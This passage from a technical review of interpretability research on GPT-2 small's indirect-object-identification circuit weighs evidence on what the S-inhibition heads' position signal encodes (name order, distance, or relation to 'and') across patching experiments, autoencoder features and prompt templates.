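- The same search fails in places that shouldn't carry the signal.

v_MLP meets only the first of these conditions. v_resid meets all but one, since its effect exceeds that of the full replacement. On the last condition, Wu and colleagues found interchange accuracies of about zero when they trained directions at single tokens before END, so the search doesn't succeed everywhere in the residual stream. The effect of v_grad stays below that of the full replacement, and v_grad separates the two name orders in unpatched runs, although it was constructed to be readable. Because v_resid and v_grad have different weaknesses and lie close together, the S-inhibition heads probably send the position signal roughly along them in normal runs.

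## Whether "position" means a place, an order or a relation to the word "and"

If the S-inhibition heads send position roughly along one direction, a single number shifts the name movers' attention toward one name or the other. The patches that support the one-direction result can't show what this number encodes, because they change position by swapping the names in the first clause. The swap changes each name's place in the sentence, whether it comes first or second, and which side of "and" it is on.

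### Four things that one swap changes

In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", S1 is the fourth token. It stands six tokens before S2, it is the second of the two names, and it comes after "and". With the names in the first clause swapped, S1 is the second token, eight tokens before S2, the first of the two names, and before "and". The position signal could encode any of these:

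- The place of S1, counted from the start of the text. A longer opening would change this signal, but extra words between S1 and S2 would not.
- The distance from S2 back to S1. Extra words between the two mentions would change it, but a longer opening would not.
- The order of the names. A third name in front of the pair would change it. Filler without names would not, and neither would a different connecting word.
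- The side of "and" on which S1 stood. A different connecting word would remove this signal, while filler elsewhere would leave it alone.

Later papers mostly assume that position means the order of the names. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* does this, and Mueller and colleagues still coded the variable as first or second in 2025. That coding works equally well if the signal is about a name's relation to "and", because in every prompt of the form "Mary and John" the first name comes before "and" and the second comes after it.

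The name movers' keys somewhat limit what "position" can mean. The model computes these keys before it reaches S2, so they can reflect a name's place, or whether another name or an "and" came earlier, but not the distance to S2. If the S-inhibition heads output a distance, something after them has to convert it into a property that the keys carry. The first name's key also can't reflect the "and" that follows it, so a signal about "and" would have to work through the second name's key, by increasing or decreasing attention to the name after "and".

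### A longer opening makes no difference

In 2022, Wang and colleagues tested whether "position" means a place in the prompt. They took the S-inhibition heads' output from prompts with longer openings and patched it into ordinary prompts. The distance between S1 and S2 was the same in both. The mean logit difference was 3.56 before the patch and 3.57 after.

A signal that encoded place would have pointed too far along the recipient sentence. If it then favoured neither name, the fit to the 2022 patching table predicts a logit difference of about 1.3, from the token signal and the small constant alone.

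Place could also work as a sliding scale, on which a higher value means "avoid the later name". A longer opening would then help on ABBA prompts, where the later name is the wrong one, and hurt on BABA prompts, and the two shifts could cancel in the mean. They are unlikely to cancel so exactly, though. The names are only two tokens apart, so a few extra words would be a large change on such a scale, and a name mover that already attends mostly to IO has more room to get worse than to improve.

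The result doesn't distinguish between distance, order and the side of "and", since a longer opening changes none of them. Wang and colleagues guessed that most of the signal encodes the distance between S1 and S2. In forum comments, they described the signal as a relative pointer, computed from the difference between the two positions, and said their evidence for this was quite small. The guess fits the source of the signal, since the duplicate token and induction heads attend from S2 back to S1 or the token after it, and their output could plausibly include that distance.

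The same distance between S1 and S2 can occur whether the name to avoid is first or second, depending on the template. In "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John", S2 comes eight tokens after S1, and the name to avoid is the first one. In "Then, Mary and John had a long argument, and afterwards John", the distance is also eight, but the name to avoid is the second one. Both sentences follow templates from the 2022 paper. To work out the name from the distance, the model would also have to account for the length of the sentence.

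### Features that depend on "and"

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds each activation as a weighted sum of a few fixed vectors, called features. Researchers work out what a feature represents by looking at the texts in which its weight is highest.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a sparse autoencoder on the combined output of the attention heads in each layer of GPT-2 small. To look for the position signal, they set the autoencoder features for layer 5, which contains induction head 5.5, to zero one at a time. Hundreds of these features are active at S2 on at least some prompts, but only three lowered the mean logit difference by more than 0.2 when removed.

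All three features respond to repeated words whose earlier mention was next to "and". Two of them matter most on BABA prompts and seem to respond when the earlier mention came before "and". The third matters most on ABBA prompts and seems to respond when that mention came after "and".

The group found similar features at S2 in layers 3 and 6. According to the paper's label for the layer 3 feature, the earlier mention comes before "and" or "or", but the caption and example texts show it nearly always coming after one of these words or an ampersand. The examples also suggest that this feature responds to joining words in general.

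Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, independently found features related to "and", and their account explains how an induction head could pick up the information. They traced contributions backward from the answer on one prompt in each order. The BABA prompt was "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", and the steps are roughly these:

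1. At "Mary", a feature marks a name that follows "and".
2. At the second "John", an induction head attends to the token after the first "John". That token is "and", so the head copies information about "and" to S2.
3. At END, features that Ge and colleagues link to the S-inhibition heads use this information to favour the name after "and".
4. The name movers attend to "Mary", whose key carries the feature from step 1, and copy the name.

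On the ABBA prompt, the token after the first "John" is "went". The activations at "went" reflect that a pair of names joined by "and" came just before, and an induction head can copy this information too. But the right name now comes before "and", so its key can't carry the information that it belongs to such a pair. Ge and colleagues found that the name movers instead use a feature for the first mention of a seemingly important person or thing. They concluded that the two orders rely on completely different features and that the mechanism isn't fully symmetrical.

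Their evidence is weaker than that of Kissane and colleagues because it rests on single examples and includes no patching test of the "and" features. They themselves call the interpretation non-rigorous. They list 7.3, 7.6 and 8.10 as S-inhibition heads, but 7.6 is not one of the usual four.

### A test that doesn't use the features

A feature's description is an interpretation, so Kissane and colleagues tested theirs by patching ordinary activations. At S2, they replaced the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6, which contain the induction heads, with outputs from altered prompts.

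One kind of donor had new names, filler such as "It was a nice day" at the start, and more filler between S1 and S2, but left S1 on the same side of "and". Patching from it kept 93% of the logit difference. Another kind of donor differed only in using "alongside" instead of "and", and patching from it kept 43%.

On this scale, 0% is the logit difference when the same outputs are set to zero, and 100% is the logit difference without a patch. As an invented example, suppose these values are 1.5 and 3.5. Then 93% corresponds to 3.36 and 43% to 2.36, so the model would still give the right name a higher logit on average in both cases.

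The table shows what each reading predicts for the logit difference, followed by the results.

| If the signal encodes | Longer opening, same distance | New names, filler at the start and between S1 and S2 | "and" becomes "alongside" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The place of S1 | falls | falls | holds |
| The distance from S2 to S1 | holds | falls | holds |
| The order of the names | holds | holds | holds |
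| The side of "and" | holds | holds | falls |
| **Result** | 3.56 before, 3.57 after | 93% kept | 43% kept |
| **Activations patched** | S-inhibition output | Attention output at S2, layers 5 and 6 | Attention output at S2, layers 5 and 6 |

The 93% result shows that distance is not the main information the induction layers send. The filler changed the distance, but the patch lost only 7% of the effect, including any loss from the new names. Duplicate token heads 0.1 and 3.0 write to S2 from earlier layers, which the patch did not change, so they could still supply some information about distance.

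### What "alongside" may have disturbed

The 43% result is harder to interpret. If the signal encoded only the order of the names, the new word shouldn't matter, because John is still the second name. Kissane and colleagues therefore rejected the order reading and proposed that the signal depends solely on which side of "and" the repeated name stood. The result counts against an order signal that ignores the connecting word, but it doesn't justify "solely".

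The remaining 43% is hard to interpret partly because the scale uses zeroed outputs as its baseline. Zero isn't a neutral value, since later components may depend on the average output of these layers, and Wang and colleagues avoided zeroing because it gave them noisy results. Almost any output from a similar sentence might score better than zeros. Patching from a sentence with the names in the opposite order, or with no repeated name, would show how a patch scores when it carries the wrong position or none. Without that comparison, the 43% could reflect order or something unrelated to position.

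The replacement also changes more than the relation to "and". On BABA prompts, the induction heads attend from S2 to the connecting word, because it is the token right after S1. Any substitute therefore changes what they copy, whether or not the model uses "and" to work out position. "John alongside Mary went to the store" is also an unusual sentence that makes John the main subject, so the model may not process the names as a pair in the same way.

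Kissane and colleagues repeated the test with five other replacements. "Plus" kept the most, at 68%, followed by "with" (47%), a comma (35%), "besides" (33%) and "including" (29%). These results make more sense if the model responds to how strongly a word joins the two names than if the signal requires the exact word "and", in which case "plus" should have done about as badly as the others. That would also fit the layer 3 feature's response to "or" and the ampersand. Alternatively, the model may represent "plus" much as it represents "and", so that the swap disturbs the induction heads less.

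These patches also concern how the model computes the signal at S2, which is separate from what the signal encodes for the name movers. The model could use "and" to determine which name came first, then send the name movers only "first" or "second".

### From S2 to the name movers

Neither patch at S2 replaced the S-inhibition heads' own output, so any conclusion about what the name movers read is an inference. Kissane and colleagues couldn't examine that output feature by feature because their autoencoders for layers 7 and 8, where those heads are, noticeably lowered the logit difference. Their autoencoders for layers 1 to 6 preserved the model's performance on the task.

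The group used path patching to remove layer 5 features only from the values that the S-inhibition heads read at S2. The same three features stood out, so they affect the answer through these heads.

The group found a further link in the model's weights by following one path from layer 5 through S-inhibition head 8.6 to the queries of name mover 9.9. For each layer 5 feature at S2, they calculated how much it would raise or lower 9.9's attention to the second name if 8.6 passed it on. Just eight pairs of features explained 62% of the variance in these scores over 100 prompts. Each pair combines one of four features at S2, for a repeated word that stood beside "and", with one of two features at the second name, for a name that follows "and".

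These pairs raise attention to the second name on BABA prompts, where it is the right answer, and lower it on ABBA prompts, where it is the wrong one. On BABA prompts, head 8.6 therefore partly promotes IO instead of suppressing S. This doesn't affect the choice between the two names, which depends only on the gap between their attention scores. It is also expected, because only the second name's key can reflect the "and", so both orders must use that key, with opposite signs. A single number that can go up or down is enough for this, as it was when Merullo and colleagues scaled the vector from head 8.10.

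The calculation covers only one path and the attention to only one of the two names, so it would miss a signal aimed at the first name's key. On IOI prompts, the name after "and" is always the second name, so the claim that the key features respond to "and" is based on their behavior in other texts.

### First and second entities

A rival reading comes from work on TinyModel, a very small language model for simple stories. A researcher who examined its autoencoder features reported finding some that track the first and second characters to appear. If a story opens with Tim meeting his friend Sally, Tim is the first entity and Sally is the second, and the features become active when the story mentions either again. The researcher suggested that such labels would let a model keep track of characters without passing along their names, and that the heads that detect repeated names in the IOI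 task may work similarly.

In GPT-2 small, S2 would then carry a label such as "second entity", and the S-inhibition heads would copy it to END. No "and" joins the two names in the story about Tim and Sally, so this kind of label doesn't need one. If the heads copied such a label, "alongside" should make no difference, so the 43% result counts against this idea as much as against plain order.

The keys are also a problem here, because TinyModel's features become active only after a character's introduction. Their equivalents in GPT-2 small would be present at S2 but not at S1 or IO, where the name movers need to read them. The feature that Ge and colleagues found for the first mention of an important person could provide the missing signal for the first name, and it is the best hint so far that GPT-2 small marks a first entity.

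Other language models keep track of order. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) reports a low-rank subspace that mainly encodes the order of entities and their attributes. Editing activations along it changed which attribute the model assigned to an entity. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) reports that an index of order explains how models retrieve related items when a text contains two or three groups of them, but not when there are more. An IOI prompt has only two names, so that limit wouldn't rule out an order signal.

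A more recent paper, *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026), gives some reason to doubt the analogy. It studies models that read a few short facts about people and then answer questions about them. One fact in each text has two people as its subject, so from then on the order of the names no longer matches the order of the facts. The researchers tried to redirect the answer with a vector chosen by the order of the names. This never produced the answer that name order predicted in any of the three models, and they concluded that the models track the order of the facts.

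"Mary and John went to the store" states one fact about two people. An index of facts would give Mary and John the same number, so it couldn't indicate which of them to avoid. If GPT-2 small tracked order with such an index, it would need something else to separate the two names, and the "and" between them is an obvious candidate. This is only an argument by analogy, since the models and the task are different.

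## Whether the mix changes with the prompt template

If the position signal depends on how a sentence joins the two names, its strength should vary across templates. The token signal probably varies less, because the S-inhibition heads can copy the name from S2 wherever the name first appeared. A template that weakens the position signal could therefore increase the token signal's share of the effect. In that case, the published weights of 2.31 for position and 0.99 for the name would hold only for prompts like those used to measure them.

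Wang and colleagues averaged over 15 very similar templates. All of them join the two names with "and", and none has a third name. Thirteen end with one person giving the other something, and the other two end with "said to". The name to avoid is always the last one mentioned before END, so a head could find it by attending to the most recent name instead of a repeated one.

None of the studies discussed so far fits the two weights separately for each template, or separately for ABBA and BABA prompts, so the evidence on whether the mix changes is indirect.

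### Performance and mix are different things

A model can do worse on one template than on another even when the token and position signals contribute in the same proportions, and it can do equally well on both while relying on different signals. The weights below are invented, and the logit difference is their sum, as in the 2022 formula.

| Template | Position weight | Token weight | Ordinary prompt | Position inverted |
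|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.4 | 1.0 | 3.4 | −1.4 |
| B | 1.0 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| C | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.7 | −0.7 |

The model does equally well on templates A and B, but inverting the position signal makes it prefer the wrong name on A but not on B. Template C has the same mix of signals as A, with half the logit difference. Averaging over A and B would give the token and position signals a weight of 1.7 each, which is wrong for both templates.

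The 2025 benchmark by Mueller and colleagues comes closest to testing whether the average mix changes with the template. It used 43 templates and still gave nearly the same ratio of position signal to name signal as the 2022 data. The average seems fairly stable across sets of two-name prompts, although individual templates could still differ greatly from it. The mix could also differ between the two name orders, since Kissane and colleagues found that different features at S2 matter on ABBA and BABA prompts.

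Measuring performance alone can't show whether the mix of token and position signals changes with the template, even when the effects on performance are large. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, accuracy on each of four templates was within 4 percentage points of the overall 79.7%. Accuracy varied far more with the object being handed over. The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts with "the keys", but on only 19 of the other 255. The failure rate for "the keys" stayed between 75% and 93% when the researchers regenerated the prompts with other random seeds.

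The study didn't test the S-inhibition heads, so this result may have nothing to do with them. It counted any first word other than the IO name as a failure, so the model could have failed just by continuing "gave the keys to" with "the".

### When both names occur twice

Prompts that repeat the correct name as well as the subject's name (S) test the S-inhibition heads more directly. Wang and colleagues inserted a short sentence such as "Mary had a good day" just before the clause that begins with the second "John". This lowered the mean logit difference from 3.55 to 1.23 and made the model prefer S on 23.4% of prompts.

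The extra sentence alone wasn't the cause, because when the group inserted the same kind of sentence about John, the logit difference was 3.64 and the model preferred S on only 0.4% of prompts. This control also gives weak evidence about the position signal. The nearest earlier mention of the last "John" is now in "John had a good day", with no "and" beside it. If the position signal had depended on that mention alone, the logit difference might well have fallen. But the S-inhibition heads could still have read the signal from the middle "John", whose own earlier mention is beside "and".

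When both names occur twice, the S-inhibition heads attend to the second mention of Mary as well as to S2. Their output would push against both "John" and "Mary" if they sent only names, and against both the first and the second place if they sent only positions. In either case, the model's preference would depend on how much more the heads take from S2 than from the extra "Mary". Either signal alone would therefore give a smaller logit difference, so the fall doesn't reveal the mix.

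The size of the fall narrows things down slightly, provided that the 2022 weights still apply. Inverting the token signal completely left a logit difference of 1.77 in the patching table, so a disturbed token signal can't explain 1.23 by itself. At least two other explanations fit:

- The position signals cancel out and the token signal survives intact. Removing the position weight of 2.31 from 3.55 leaves 1.24.
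- Both signals shrink to about 30% of their strength, as they would if the heads took 65% of their signal from S2 and 35% from the extra "Mary". With the constant of 0.28, the formula then gives 1.27.

The name accounts for nearly all of the effect under the first calculation, while the mix is unchanged under the second. The second seems more natural, because a head that attends to S2 reads both the name and the position from that token. But neither calculation accounts for the extra "Mary", which gives the name movers another copy of the right answer to attend to.

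### DoubleIO and TripleIO prompts

*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* extended this test in 2024, with 200 prompts of each kind. A DoubleIO prompt mentions the indirect object twice, for example by adding "Mary was happy" before "John gave a drink to". A TripleIO prompt adds another sentence about Mary, so the right answer becomes the most frequent name.

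The team measured the logit difference for the full model, the circuit Wang and colleagues had described, and a circuit rebuilt for each new kind of prompt.

| Prompts | Full model | 2022 circuit | Rebuilt circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The circuit did better than the full model on both new kinds of prompt. It should have failed on both if it worked by removing every repeated name.

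The isolated circuit succeeds because of how it is tested, an effect the team calls S2 Hacking. Researchers replace all activations outside the circuit with averages, and the 2022 circuit includes the duplicate token heads only at S2. The test therefore erases the information that "Mary" is also repeated, and the S-inhibition heads receive a repetition signal only for "John", the name they should suppress. S2 Hacking doesn't explain how the full model behaves, because the full model keeps the information about both names.

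The rebuilt circuits restore the connections that start from the extra mentions of Mary. They use the same 26 heads, with 10 more connections for DoubleIO and 20 more for TripleIO. Compared with the 2022 circuit, their logit difference is much closer to the full model's on TripleIO prompts but only slightly closer on DoubleIO prompts. The extra connections work against the right answer, as expected if they carry a signal to avoid Mary. So the model uses the same heads on all three kinds of prompt. That makes a completely different mix less likely, but the heads could still send the two signals in different proportions.

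Differences between the heads could cause this. In the full model, head 8.6 divides its attention about equally between S2 and the extra "Mary", while 8.10 favours S2 and heads 7.3 and 7.9 favour it strongly. Head 8.6 therefore contributes little to the choice on these prompts. If it normally carries more position than name, losing its contribution would shift the overall mix towards the name. Mueller and colleagues put 8.6 in their position group, although their evidence for a division of labour was weak.

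Wording matters too. A single extra mention of Mary lowered the logit difference by 65% in the 2022 experiment and by 39% on the DoubleIO prompts. (The 2024 paper's figure of about 89% for how often the model predicts IO over S appears to be a probability calculated from the mean logit difference. It isn't comparable with the 76.6% of prompts on which Wang and colleagues found the model preferring IO.)

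The DoubleIO experiment also separates the two name orders, but only for performance. Both the full model and the rebuilt circuit did better when IO came first. The researchers traced this to head 2.2, a previous token head that attends mostly to whichever name comes first. It isn't obvious why this would help, because previous token heads make it easier for induction heads to recognise a later mention as a repeat, so extra attention to the first "Mary" should strengthen the signal to avoid her. They left a closer study of this mechanism to later work.

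Repeating the right name can also have almost no effect. An informal experiment posted online repeated it inside a place name, comparing "John and Mary went to Mary Park" with "John and Mary went to Cedar Park". Across 128 matched pairs from eight templates, the repetition lowered the logit difference by 0.23 on average, and lowered the share of prompts on which the model preferred the right name from 95.4% to 94.5%.

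The duplicate token heads responded to the repetition, placing more than half of their attention on the earlier "Mary", but the S-inhibition heads mostly kept attending to S2. Whether the S-inhibition heads attend to the repeated mention seems to matter more than whether a name is a repeat. In all of these prompts S2 is the last name before END, which may be part of why the S-inhibition heads attend to it.

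### More than two candidates

A longer list of candidates changes what the position signal has to do. Merullo and colleagues built a laundry list task in which the first sentence lists some objects to buy, the second repeats all but one in a different order, and GPT-2 small has to name the missing object. For example, a prompt with three objects might list a pencil, a cup and a leash, then repeat the leash and the pencil, and stop where "cup" belongs. They made 250 prompts for each list length from 3 to 20.

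The S-inhibition heads attend to the repeated objects on this task, much as they attend to S2 on IOI prompts. But when the researchers scaled the vector from head 8.10 that had controlled the choice between two names, name mover 9.9 attended only to the first or the last object at every setting.

Suppose the keys of three objects have the values 1, 0 and −1 along the position direction, and the query has the value q. The attention scores are then q, 0 and −q. The first object has the highest score if q is positive and the last one does if q is negative, so the middle object never scores higher than both of the others.

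With a second dimension, a query can give the middle object the highest score. If the keys are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), the query (0, 4) gives scores of 0, 4 and 0. One number is enough on IOI prompts because they have only two names, so there is no middle one to select.

The group then varied three vectors together, each from −100 to 100 in steps of 10. The vectors were 7.9.6, 8.6.2 and one labeled 8.6.10 in the paper, probably a misprint for a part of head 8.10. Different regions of this three-dimensional space directed head 9.9 to different objects in the list. The regions narrowed as the lists grew and began to break up at around nine or ten objects.

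Choosing the region that matched the right answer raised accuracy from 64% to 86% with three objects, and to about 51% with eight, roughly what the unmodified model achieves with four. But the experimenters used the correct answer's place in the list to choose the region. The result therefore shows that the name movers can follow a position signal in three dimensions, but not that the S-inhibition heads normally send one that precise. Merullo and colleagues suspect that the model can't make full use of this space on its own.

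This is good evidence that the single position direction reflects the two-name prompts on which researchers found it. For example, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* used three templates with two names each. A description such as "first or second" fits those prompts but may not fit a longer list of names.

The laundry list experiment doesn't measure the token signal, because the inserted vectors contain no object names. Names may matter more in longer lists. A head that attends to several repeated objects can write a signal against each name, regardless of where the object appears in the list, while position signals for the same objects have to share a few dimensions. But the model becomes less accurate as the lists grow, so any extra help from the names isn't enough to offset the added difficulty.

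### Lists in ordinary text

IOI prompts are artificial, and the S-inhibition heads presumably do something useful on other text. Merullo and colleagues searched OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages, for places where these heads attend strongly to earlier words. They found mostly lists and other passages where repetition would be wrong. After "serotonin, dopamine, and", for instance, the heads attend to the items already listed.

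These examples show where the heads attend, but not what they write along the position direction. On IOI prompts, the duplicate token and induction heads supply most of the position signal, but "serotonin" has no earlier mention in this list, so those heads have no repetition to detect there. In an ordinary list, the S-inhibition heads might instead copy the word they attend to, which would be a token signal, or its position. Either would help the model avoid a repetition, and none of these studies separated the two.

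The same question applies to a task about coloured objects, which *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) studied in GPT-2 medium because GPT-2 small did poorly on it. After one worked example, the prompt describes three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. The model always chose one of the three colours but was right only 49.6% of the time.

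About 78% of the most important heads were the same as on the IOI task, but the inhibition heads contributed nothing useful. They spread their attention over all three colours and the answer to the worked example, and patching in their output from another prompt slightly improved the logit difference. Other heads, which gather information from the question, had most of the influence on which colour the model chose. On a task like this, the relative strength of the token and position signals does little to explain how the model reaches its answer.

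The researchers then forced the three inhibition heads to divide their attention between the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 81.5%, and the heads that copy a colour to the output attended less to the wrong colours. When the researchers also forced a negative mover head to attend to the wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%.

The colours in these prompts aren't repeated, so the inhibition heads couldn't have relied on a signal that a word had appeared earlier. Their output must have come from the colour words they attended to, whether it carried the colour itself or its position in the sentence. This suggests that heads of this type can steer a choice without the repetition signal that matters so much on IOI prompts. However, the result comes from a different model with a forced attention pattern, so it can't show which signal GPT-2 small would rely on more in ordinary text.

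### How one object word can change the S-inhibition output

The model's mistakes provide the clearest recent evidence that the S-inhibition output varies within the standard templates. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) generated prompts from 15 template families in both name orders. GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 test prompts. When the researchers replaced everything outside the 2022 circuit with average activations, the circuit reproduced nearly all of the model's correct choices but only 15.2% of these errors.

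They looked for the missing influences by adding heads at particular tokens to the circuit. With 63 additions, the circuit reproduced 75.1% of the errors in a new set of 26,000 prompts, up from 14.2%. They examined how each of the 137 newly reproduced errors arose.

Most of them involved the S-inhibition heads. The researchers took the altered output that these heads produce in the larger circuit by attending to S2, and patched it into the queries of the original circuit's name movers, including the negative and backup ones. This was enough to make the original circuit predict the wrong name on 120 of the 137 prompts.

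The object word was one cause of the errors. In one example, Courtney "gave a bone to" Sara, and the model preferred "Courtney". The team replaced the information that the added heads read from the object with information from the word "snack", leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. The circuit then chose the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts. When they repeated this but held the S-inhibition output at its value from before the replacement, the circuit got 68 of those 107 prompts wrong again. The object therefore affects the answer partly through the S-inhibition heads, even though it is neither the name to avoid nor that name's position.

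These cases are rare, about one prompt in 190, and Zhang and colleagues didn't report them by template or separate the token signal from the position signal. In nine of the 15 templates that Wang and colleagues published, the object comes only after S2, so changing it can't alter the name or position information the model computes at S2. It can change how strongly the S-inhibition heads attend to S2, which scales both parts of a head's signal from S2 by the same factor. The overall mix would then change only if the object affected some heads more than others and the heads carried the two signals in different proportions.
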